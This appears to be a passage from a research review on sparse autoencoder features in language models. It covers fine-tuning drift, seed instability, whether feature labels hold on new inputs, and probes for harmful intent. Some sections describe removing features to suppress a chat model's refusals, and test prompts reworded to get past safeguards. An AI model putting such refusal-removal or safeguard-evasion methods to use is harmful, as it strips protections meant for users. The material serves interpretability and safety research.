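If a base model's activations already vary along the refusal direction, fine-tuning may mainly change which inputs produce that variation. Galichin and colleagues propose a general version of this idea, which they call feature drift, where fine-tuning mostly keeps the base model's features but changes when and how strongly they are active.

They start from the modest rise in FVU, described in the first section, when base-model dictionaries reconstruct chat models' activations. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with only a quarter as much training data.

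To test whether transfer works only because fine-tuning hardly changes the activations, the team ran the same text through the base and chat versions of each model and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the base dictionary's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations. Of the features active for either activation, only 10–50% were active for both, so the dictionary was rebuilding the changed activations with largely different features.

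Both results are weak tests of feature drift. Selecting tokens with very different activations makes the distance in the first ratio large, and such activations would probably use different features even within one model. A dictionary can also reduce its error by using features that represent something else, as the legal-text example in the previous section showed.

A causal test on Gemma 2 2B gives stronger support. Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features whose mean strength in the chat model rose most from harmless to harmful instructions, and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. When they repeated the selection using the base model's activations, only five features appeared in both sets.

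| Features selected from | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before any removal, all responses to harmful prompts were safe. Removing the combination of features selected from the chat model was about as effective as removing the true direction, so a dictionary trained on a base model contains features that help control refusal in the chat version. The contrast between the two sets of features is less conclusive. The team read the chat model at the end of a chat template and the base model after a line break in a plain prompt, and this difference in format could account for some of the change in features.

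These results are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the 64 features capture only 0.51², or 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. That 26% was enough to prevent refusals, but a concept spread over dozens of features is much harder to recognise from a list of active features than one with its own feature.

### Retraining and fine-tuning on chat data

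Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope dictionaries for chat models had a related gap: their training data included no responses from the models. The team had trained them on the chat models' activations on pre-training text formatted as user prompts. Smith and colleagues suspected that these dictionaries lacked features specific to chat, and compared two main remedies: training new dictionaries from scratch on chat data alone, and fine-tuning the existing ones on it.

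They also varied the fine-tuning. Some runs started from the base model's dictionaries and others from the chat model's. Some started from an earlier point in the original training, to keep the total number of steps the same. In others, the team first re-initialised a share of the features, in case the existing ones were all in use and couldn't adapt to new concepts. They also tried adding the prompts used to train probes for harmful intent.

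Both main remedies improved probes built on the dictionaries' features, but probes on the raw activations still did better. The team found little systematic difference between the approaches, as long as the data included the model's responses. They recommend taking a dictionary trained on pre-training text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data, because this is the easiest method and worked about as well as any other. Re-initialising features did not clearly improve probing and may have made the features harder to interpret, perhaps because the fine-tuning run was too short to train the new ones fully. The comparison relied heavily on one probing task, so it can't show whether the methods learn the same rare features.

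Fine-tuning can also restore a dictionary's reconstruction without restoring its features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on their own output for five rounds and compared them with control models given the same amount of training on real text. Dictionaries from before this training performed steadily worse on the self-trained models relative to the controls. In Gemma 2 2B, the decline was small in an early layer and large in a late one.

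Fine-tuning the dictionaries removed most of the difference in reconstruction. In Pythia-160M, however, classifiers that used only one, two or five features still did worse on the self-trained models than on the controls. Classifiers that used all the features did about equally well on both, so the information was still there but less concentrated in single features. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind.

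Gupte and colleagues use a linear autoencoder with no sparsity penalty to explain how a concept can become spread across several features. Two dictionaries with different directions can span the same subspace and so produce identical reconstructions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild any point in a plane, and so can (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) if strengths may be negative. A concept along (1, 0) needs one feature in the first dictionary but two in the second. The sparsity requirement in a real SAE favours the first dictionary, so the argument doesn't establish how often concepts become spread out in practice.

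### Specialised dictionaries

The same approach extends from chat to specialised subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained its clinical dictionaries on about 50 million tokens. On medical text, they explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries at a similar L0. About 94% of the training examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the team put all examples into a uniform layout, so part of the gain may come from fitting that layout. Testing on medical text also doesn't measure how much worse a specialised dictionary may perform on other text.

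Muhamed and colleagues show how much the form of the data can matter. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from general web text, then fine-tuned a dictionary for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. Retrieving text by matching words gave reasonable results on physics papers but generalised poorly to physics instructions. Retrieving it by similarity of meaning did better on both. Training repeatedly on the original physics sample improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions.

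*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how a dictionary does worse on ordinary text unlike its training data. The experiments began with a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on educational web pages. It explained 0.719 of the variance on ordinary text from that source, but only 0.455 on Russian and 0.348 on Japanese.

Their method leaves this dictionary unchanged and trains a second one with 1,024 features on text from the new domain. The second dictionary reads the same activation x but learns to predict the first one's error, x − x̂. The new reconstruction is x̂ + ê, where ê is the second dictionary's output. The team compared this with three alternatives: adding 1,024 new features to the original dictionary and training only those, fine-tuning the whole dictionary, and "stitching", which copies the 1,024 features that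 changed most during fine-tuning back into the original. Each method used a billion tokens per domain.

| Method | Chemistry | Ordinary text, after chemistry | Russian | Ordinary text, after Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.571 | 0.719 | 0.455 | 0.719 |
| Second dictionary for the error | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| New features in the original | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
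| Stitching | 0.590 | 0.715 | 0.505 | 0.702 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 0.448 | 0.829 | 0.517 |

Full fine-tuning explained the most variance in the new domain but the least on ordinary text. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the dictionary's L0 on ordinary text rose from 50 to 95 even though its reconstruction got much worse, because ordinary text had become out of distribution for it. This fine-tuning used a billion tokens from a single domain, so the brief fine-tuning that Smith and colleagues recommend may do less damage. But Koriagin and colleagues also varied the length of fine-tuning and the mix of general and specialised text, and the second dictionary still gave a better balance between performance in the new domain and on ordinary text.

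The second dictionary does little harm on ordinary text because its features are rarely active there. During training, a BatchTopK rule activates an average of five features per token. After training, the team replaced this rule with fixed thresholds, so a token can activate none of the new features. When that happens, the second dictionary's output is exactly zero because it has no decoder offset. Three such dictionaries, for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates, could run together with little loss, and the explained variance on ordinary text remained above 0.71.

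This protection depends on sufficient training. Second dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on ordinary text by up to 31%, while those trained on more than 200 million reduced it by less than 1%. The method therefore suits domains that people can identify in advance and have plenty of text for, but it doesn't help with unanticipated kinds of input.

### Different seeds, different features

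Even with the same data, a dictionary's features depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of independently trained dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two of about 33,000 for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Some features found with only one seed had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. A missing feature therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept, or even that the concept was missing from the dictionary's training data.

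Smaller dictionaries learn more consistent features across random seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under another seed was 91.8% for 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features. Larger dictionaries have more room for rare concepts, but which ones they learn depends more on chance. Paulo and Belrose also found more matches between seeds with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, and the features that were active least often tended to have no match.

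In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing when the dictionary was trained with another seed, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. As a group, these rarer features spanned similar subspaces in every run, so the dictionaries were partly using different directions to cover the same region, as in the example of the plane.

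Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But these tests average over many tokens, so they could miss a feature that matters greatly on a few unusual inputs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often, and these explained nearly as much variance as the usual dictionaries. Stable features tend to be the more common ones, so selecting for stability could leave out rare concepts.

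Chance could also have affected the refusal results, since Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary on each combination of network and text. The random seed may partly determine whether a dictionary has a single feature close to the refusal direction. But chat text also had an advantage in separately trained dictionaries for the base model and for instructions alone, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

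Some training methods make dictionaries more consistent across seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports this improvement for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries, and attributes a rival method's stability gains to shared starting weights. A shared starting point probably also explains the high agreement in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026). In that paper, retraining dictionaries for the vision-language model PaliGemma 2 with a different seed and data order gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 between features with the same index. Independent runs would number their features arbitrarily, so the matching indices suggest that both runs adapted the same earlier dictionary. The agreement shows that the adaptation is reproducible, but both runs may have inherited the earlier dictionary's gaps.

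## Whether feature labels hold on unusual inputs

A feature's label can fail on new data even if the feature reappears under every random seed. The label is based on a sample of inputs that activate the feature, usually from a single corpus, but its wording is general. The label "legal text", for example, implies that the feature is active only on legal text, and on all legal text, in any corpus.

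Let N be the set of inputs on which a feature is active, and C the set of inputs to which its label applies. On new data, the label can fail in three ways:

- The feature is active where the label doesn't apply, on inputs in N but not in C. The "legal text" feature did this in the earlier three-atom example.
- The feature is silent where the label does apply, on inputs in C but not in N.
- The feature tracks something else. The new inputs in N have a clear common property, but it isn't the one in the label.

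How often a feature's label is wrong can change with the corpus even if the feature doesn't. Suppose a feature labeled "legal text" is active on 90% of legal texts and 0.1% of all others. In a corpus where one text in 100 is legal, the label is correct for about 90% of the texts that activate the feature. If only one text in 10,000 is legal, it is correct for about 8% of them.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

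Researchers found the third kind of failure before SAEs became common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) examined individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of the vectors that the language model BERT produces for whole sentences. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly were about historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these corpora could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

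Neuron 221 was typical. Across four corpora, the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Within a single corpus, both annotators in a pair found a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences 80% of the time, compared with 14% for ten random sentences. For random directions in BERT's activation space, the rate was 82%. We have no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern among the strongest examples is weak evidence for a label.

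Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. The four corpora occupy largely separate regions of the activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be similar. The sentences farthest along a direction in one corpus are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. The farthest sentences in another corpus lie in a different region and share a different topic. Annotators' readiness to see patterns adds to the effect.

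Some directions did keep a meaning. The team sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. Some trends also appear to have reversed. While 9.9% of pairs had a steady trend in both the novels and a general sample of Wikipedia, only 8.6% of pairs had trends in the same direction.

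SAE features might be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons. A ReLU feature has a threshold, so it may not activate at all in a corpus that lacks its concept, whereas every direction has ten top-scoring sentences in any corpus. But no large published study seems to have tested SAE labels written from one corpus on another, so the evidence on whether they carry over comes mostly from selected features.

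### From text to images

The most striking evidence that labels can hold on unusual inputs comes from dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained only on text. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active on images of the bridge. A feature for security vulnerabilities in code was active on images of people bypassing security measures, and one for software backdoors was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. When the team gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages other than English, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature for each of these languages.

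The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet probably responds to pictures of the bridge mainly because of how the network represents them. The network accepts images as well as text, so pictures are out of distribution only for the dictionary, which was trained on text. If the network represents a picture of the bridge and a mention of it along similar directions, a feature fitted to the text will also be active on the picture. The dictionary can't create this similarity where the network lacks it.

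Templeton and colleagues see the image results as cause for optimism, but call them "very preliminary" and warn against inferring too much from them. The results are selected examples, and the team did not report how often features activated on unrelated images or failed to activate on matching ones.

Inputs chosen to challenge a label can also help correct it. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which might suggest the label "typos". The team found that it was inactive on typos in English prose but active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. Without these tests, the label "typos" would have wrongly included misspelled prose and left out division by zero.

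### A refusal feature that reverses in Japanese

A small experiment with the chat model Gemma 2 2B gives a counterexample. The researcher took 200 entries from a set of harmful requests, each with a plain version and a version reworded to get past the model's safeguards. He used a language model to translate them into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, then tested whether the strength of each SAE feature predicted Gemma's refusals in each language.

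One feature predicted refusal in English, with a logistic regression coefficient of +0.98. In Japanese its coefficient was −0.79, so stronger activation was associated with fewer refusals. Dozens of other features that predicted refusal in English mostly lost this relationship in the other languages, and for some it reversed.

Much of that loss could come from how the features were chosen. The dictionary has about 16,000 features, and the reversing feature had a p-value of 0.014 in English. If no feature were related to refusal, about 230 could have a p-value that low by chance. Features selected for a strong correlation in one sample will usually have a weaker one in the next, even in the same language, so a second set of English prompts would have been a useful control.

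The reversal itself is harder to explain by selection. The Japanese test was only for a positive correlation and gave p = 0.999, so a test for a negative one would give about 0.001, although this feature was one example among many comparisons. The reversal could also have other causes. A second language model classified responses as refusals from their first 30 tokens, which might end before a politely worded Japanese refusal becomes explicit, and nobody checked the translations. The result is a reason to test labels in each language where people will use them, but it is weak evidence that feature meanings generally reverse.

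### Labels as sets

Zhang and colleagues offer a more exact way to describe these failures. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with the set on which a "unit" is active. A unit consists of one or more features and counts as active only when all of them are. If X is the known data, a unit can match a concept C in three increasingly demanding ways:

- Detection requires the unit to be active on all of C, except perhaps for a part with zero probability. It may be active on anything else too.
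- Separation requires it to be active on all of C and on nothing else in X.
- Approximation compares the unit with C over the whole activation space, including places where X has no data.

The error in approximation is

ν(C Δ θ),

where θ is the region in which the unit is active, C Δ θ contains every point that belongs to exactly one of the two sets, and ν is a probability distribution that may give weight to points outside X.

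For example, suppose activations are single numbers. In the known data, inputs with the concept have activations between 1 and 2, and all others have activations between −2 and 0. A feature that is active above 0.5 detects and separates the concept, so its label is right on every known input. The feature is also active at 10, where no known data support the label. If ν puts 20% of its weight near 10 and those points lack the concept, the approximation error is at least 0.2. Combining the feature with a second one that is active below 3 gives a unit that is active only between 0.5 and 3, which removes this error.

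Enclosing a region in a space with n dimensions takes at least n + 1 flat boundaries, so a unit of ReLU features needs at least 769 features to enclose a region among activations of 768 numbers. Any smaller unit that is active somewhere is active on a region that extends without limit in some direction. This causes errors only if real inputs reach the distant parts of that region, and the known data can't establish whether they do. Testing a label on known data can show detection or separation, but a claim of approximation also requires an assumption about which unusual inputs will occur.

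### Excluding unfamiliar inputs and recognising new concepts

A feature that does not activate on unfamiliar inputs avoids false activations, but it might also miss some examples of its own concept. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a set of images from ten easily distinguished classes, using activations from the vision model DINOv3. They created artificial points that resembled the real activations in length and in angle to the average image but had otherwise random directions. They then selected the features that best matched each class while excluding the artificial points.

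When artificial points made up 20% of the data, only 2.2% of them fell inside the selected regions. Increasing the share of artificial points made the selection stricter about unfamiliar points, but the error on real images from familiar classes rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU dictionaries and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK. According to the paper, random directions may also be easier to exclude than real images that lie close to a known class.

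In a second experiment, the team left one class, tench (a fish), out of the dictionaries' training data and searched for features that could identify it. They measured success with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected images that are tench) and recall (the share of tench images selected).

| Dictionary | F1, tench in training data | F1, tench left out |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
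| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

When the training data included tench, a single TopK feature reached the score of 0.98. When it excluded tench, the best result came from combining features learned from the other nine classes. The ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.61, so it missed 39% of the tench images. The error on the other nine classes hardly changed.

Features can therefore partly identify a concept that was absent from the dictionary's training data, but their labels would not show this. Labels written from the training images would describe patterns in the other nine classes, and finding the right combination of features required labelled tench images. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a linear boundary, so features may identify other new concepts less well.

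The paper also compares SAE features with a linear classifier trained on the raw activations for Imagenette. The classifier had an F1 of about 0.998, against 0.897 for the best combination of TopK features and 0.752 for ReLU. But the classifier had more supervision, because it fitted all its weights to the class labels, while the search for feature combinations used the labels only to choose features. The classifier was also scored on the same images it was trained on. The activations do contain the distinction between the classes, but it isn't clear how much of the gap in F1 comes from the SAE dictionaries.

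### What a label score measures

The usual score for a feature label measures how well a language model can predict the feature's activity from the label. The score depends on the language models used and on the test inputs, which typically come from the same corpus as the examples used to write the label. A high score is therefore evidence that the label holds on that corpus.

Even within the corpus, random sampling can miss what a feature does. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have a 90% chance of containing neither. The label could then mention only Socrates, or something else entirely, and scorers could not detect the mistake from the sample. To avoid this, they usually add activating examples, but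 these are then more common in the sample than in the corpus.

The change in proportions can greatly affect a label's score. Zhang and colleagues studied features of Gemma 2 2B on about 169,000 vocabulary tokens and looked for the most specific feature that was active on most tokens beginning with a given letter. They showed thirty tokens that activated the feature and thirty that didn't to Claude Haiku 5.5, and asked it for a rule that distinguished them. For the letter b, the rule scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The feature was also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", in which the b comes later.

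A calculation gives similar figures. Suppose a rule selects 95% of the tokens that activate a feature and 10% of those that don't. In a sample with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.93. If only 6% of all tokens activate the feature, the 10% error rate applies to the other 94%, and F1 drops to 0.54. A label can therefore score well on a balanced sample and still be too broad for ordinary use.

Scores also depend on how strongly the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues scored about 1,000 activations for each selected feature, drawn from the dictionary's training data. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, but weak ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A label may therefore be unreliable on an unusual input that activates the feature only weakly, even if its score on strong activations was excellent.

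### Scoring on a second corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. For an SAE, this would mean using a feature's original label to predict its activity on a new corpus. If the label predicts poorly, writing a second label from examples in that corpus helps explain why. If the second label predicts well, the feature tracks something else in the new corpus. If it also predicts poorly, the feature may have no simple description there.

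Combining several corpora into one is easier but gives a weaker test. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took this approach in response to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. It studied neurons that predict a particular next token. The strongest prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, which makes a pattern found in only one source less likely. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text.

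Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of BERT neurons on the ten most strongly activating sentences from each of two corpora. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other, so a combined top-ten list would have contained no sentences from the second corpus. A label written from that list could have been wrong for that entire corpus.

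### Features that stay silent on similar text

False activations are easier to test for than missed activations, because the inputs that activate a feature are simple to collect. To find inputs that should activate it but don't, researchers first need examples of the concept from another source. Templeton and colleagues reported trouble measuring missed activations, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, which would explain why it doesn't activate on some matching text.

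Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test features without using their labels. They give a language model 15 short passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. They applied the method to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

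With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 could be chance results. A feature that is active on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of being active on five or fewer of the ten, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being active on two or fewer, so the 23 are unlikely to be chance results.

The new passages might also have failed to activate the features because they didn't resemble the originals. To check this, human judges compared 62 passages that had not activated a feature with examples that had. They rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature, so poor resemblance doesn't explain most of the failures.

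One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one does. A mathematics feature might not activate on algebra if the dictionary also has an algebra feature. Zhang and colleagues describe a TopK dictionary in which the feature for tokens beginning with "s" did not activate on 682 of them, and 306 of those activated a feature for "st" instead. In their TopK dictionaries, the cause was usually the rank interference described earlier, and an unusual input could also produce that interference.

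Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. This is a problem for attempts to cover rare concepts by adding features, since a larger dictionary may have a feature for a concept, but one that doesn't activate consistently.

Their figures probably understate the problem for unusual inputs. They excluded rare features, meaning those with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature dictionary. The generated passages also imitated the examples, so the test didn't cover cases where the same concept appears in another language, format or subject area.

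### Text written from a label

Generating text from a feature's label instead of from examples tests the label and the feature together. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure "generative accuracy", which is how often text that a language model writes from a label activates the feature. It compares labels from Neuronpedia, an online platform for SAE features, with labels from a language model that the researchers trained to write them. The table gives results for two layers of each network.

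| Source of labels | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini | 21% and 28% | 34% and 28% | 38% and 16% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% and 49% | 56% and 50% | 44% and 19% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 39% and 49% | 54% and 47% | 35% and 19% |
| Trained model | 46% and 55% | 58% and 52% | 54% and 27% |

In every case, more than 60% of the texts written from the default GPT-4o-mini labels failed to activate the feature. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the default label mentioned coding syntax and web development, and a passage about HTML written from it gave an activation of 0. The trained model's label named the Dart programming language and parts of its software library, and a passage written from it gave 135.5.

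A failure can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature is insensitive. Comparing labels helps separate the two, because the features stay the same in each column. On Gemma 2 9B, labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly twice the generative accuracy of the default labels, so poor labels must account for many of the failures. In preliminary tests, Tian and colleagues similarly found that adding automated descriptions to the activating examples made the generated text less likely to activate the feature. They suspect the descriptions were too general.

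The best labels still failed about half the time on the two smaller networks, and 73% of the time in one layer of the largest. Some of these failures may be due to insensitive features, and others to labels that remain too broad. The figures don't allow a direct estimate of how many failures have each cause, because He et al. and Tian et al. used different dictionaries and selected features differently.

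A label can also have high generative accuracy without being complete, because naming only one of the feature's strong triggers can be enough to score well. The training method may encourage this, since it ranks candidate labels by the highest activation among several generated texts. The passage about Dart had an activation 68% above 80.6, the highest value recorded for its feature, so it confirms that Dart is a strong trigger but isn't typical of the text that usually activates the feature.

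### Weighting labels by the activity they explain

An average label score usually gives every feature the same weight, although some features are far more active than others. One could weight each score by how often its feature is active, but this would give a feature that is always slightly active more influence than one that is occasionally very strong. Zhang and Wang instead use dominance, which is a feature's share of the total feature strength on an input,

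ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x),

averaged over inputs. In the dictionaries they evaluated, which have thousands of features each, the ten most frequently active ones accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total strength, and for over 30% in some.

They also found that the most dominant features tend to be less interpretable. Suppose ten features in a dictionary of 1,000 have label scores of 0.5, and the other 990 have scores of 0.9. The plain average is 0.896. If the ten account for 30% of the total strength, the average weighted by strength is 0.78, which better reflects how much of the dictionary's activity the labels describe.

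Dominance also depends on the corpus. A feature that is almost never active on ordinary text has almost no weight in the average, even if it would be the strongest feature on an unusual input. Assessing the labels for a particular kind of unusual input requires calculating dominance on examples of that input and checking the labels of the features that dominate there.

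## Classifiers built on dictionary features

A dictionary feature can be useful to a classifier even if its label is wrong, because the classifier reads only the feature's strength. A k-sparse probe computes its score from k chosen features,

s(x) = b + Σ vᵢ fᵢ(x),

where the sum covers the chosen features, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, and the weights vᵢ and offset b come from labelled examples. The usual way to choose the features is to compare each feature's mean strength on positive and negative examples, and keep the k with the largest differences.

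### Why a few features might transfer better

A dense probe can give weight to thousands of coordinates, so it can pick up many weak spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues expected a probe on a few meaningful features to pick up fewer of these correlations, and so to do better on unusual inputs. They assumed that a concept such as harmful intent is a simple combination of more basic ones, such as danger and violence, and that the dictionary has a feature or a small group of features for each basic concept.

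A dense probe usually ignores directions in which its labelled examples never varied, but a feature probe can respond to some of them. While the chosen features stay active, the feature probe's score is linear in x, with weight vector Σ vᵢeᵢ. The encoder directions eᵢ were learned from the much larger body of text used to train the dictionary, in which those directions may have varied.

A probe that uses few features can still use the wrong ones. In the earlier worked example, positive examples were (1, 3) and negative ones (−1, −3), with the concept in the first coordinate and formatting in the second. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each coordinate, active when the coordinate is positive. The mean strength of the concept feature differs by 1 between the classes, and that of the formatting feature by 3, so a 1-sparse probe uses only the formatting feature. Without the formatting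 cue, the 1-sparse probe's AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.68 for the dense probe.

The main objection to feature probes is that an SAE discards information. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why classifiers on features tend to do worse than classifiers on raw activations. Since the features are a function of the activation, the best possible classifier on the features can't beat the best possible classifier on the activation. However, this is guaranteed only if the classifiers can take any form. A linear probe on features can beat every linear probe on the activation, because the features' thresholds make it nonlinear in the activation. A probe trained on ordinary data is also rarely the best one for unusual data, so discarding information could help if the SAE discards spurious cues.

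### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on the cleaned HarmBench and Alpaca prompts described earlier to detect harmful requests, whether or not the model would refuse them. The shifted test set combined harmful requests from AdvBench, prompts that models often refuse because they look toxic, and an internal chat dataset.

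The team made both sets harder with two kinds of modified prompt. Some harmful requests included text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for a harmless operation on its wording. The shifted set used different modifications from the training set, and where the modifications varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones. This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples.

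A dense probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes on a single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training set. With about 20 features, the probes fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on held-out examples from the same sources, but they transferred clearly worse than the dense probe, although the team had predicted they would transfer better.

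This result did not depend much on the details of the method. Choosing features with an L1-penalised regression worked about as well as choosing them by mean difference. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt worked only slightly better than reading it at the end of the user's turn. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. The table shows the resulting drop in AUROC.

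| Dictionary | Training data | Ordinary test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original dictionary, the loss is about 27 times as large on shifted data as on ordinary test data. On the shifted data, the probe on the activation misranks at most about one pair of prompts in 1,000, while the probe on the reconstruction misranks about one in 20. Tested on ordinary data alone, the reconstruction would have seemed to preserve nearly all the information the probe uses.

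The reconstruction may lack part of the signal that distinguishes harmful intent in the shifted prompts. Or the signal may survive, but a probe trained on reconstructions may learn a direction that transfers less well. Training a probe on labelled reconstructions of the shifted prompts would help separate these explanations.

Smith and colleagues suspect that k-sparse probes transfer poorly for a mixture of reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts or represent them poorly. Spurious cues may also have features as clear as those for the true signal, as in the formatting example.

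The dense probe was within about 0.001 of perfect, so feature probes had almost no room to do better in this experiment. Cleaning the data using SAE features had probably helped the dense probe too. Feature probes would have more room to show an advantage on data like Wang and colleagues' malicious prompts, on which dense probes transferred badly.

Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority after this experiment and similar findings elsewhere. They also cite a test by Apollo Research in which linear probes on activations beat feature probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

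### Whether a question has an answer

Harmful intent is only one broad concept. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied another, answerability, or whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They trained dense probes and single-feature probes for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. They then tested the probes on four other datasets:

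- IDK, which has passages and questions in a similar style
- BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage
- equations, some with an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a named person, who is either a well-known actor or invented

On SQuAD itself, the best features at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the dense probe. Both transferred unevenly. A few features matched the dense probe on IDK, and both methods did well on equations, but the features did badly on BoolQ. The dense probe did badly on the actor questions, and some features did considerably better. At layer 20, both methods did poorly on the actor questions, and only one feature beat chance.

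Comparing the dense probe with the best of several features on each new dataset overstates how well the features perform, because a user without labels for the new data wouldn't know which feature to choose.

The main results also use each feature's score before the activation function. That score is linear in x, so each probe is a dense probe whose direction comes from the dictionary instead of the labelled examples. Where such a probe beats the trained one, a better direction existed, but training on SQuAD did not find it. Yoo and Skapars found the same for deception when they searched among principal components.

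For each dataset, Heindrich and colleagues found a feature with an accuracy above 80% when they selected features using that dataset's own labels. These were not the features they had selected using SQuAD. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it was generally not much better than using the best single feature. The team concludes that the standard search can fail even when the dictionary contains good features. Dense probes were also unreliable, since their accuracy on the new datasets depended heavily on which training examples were randomly sampled.

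### A comparison over 113 datasets

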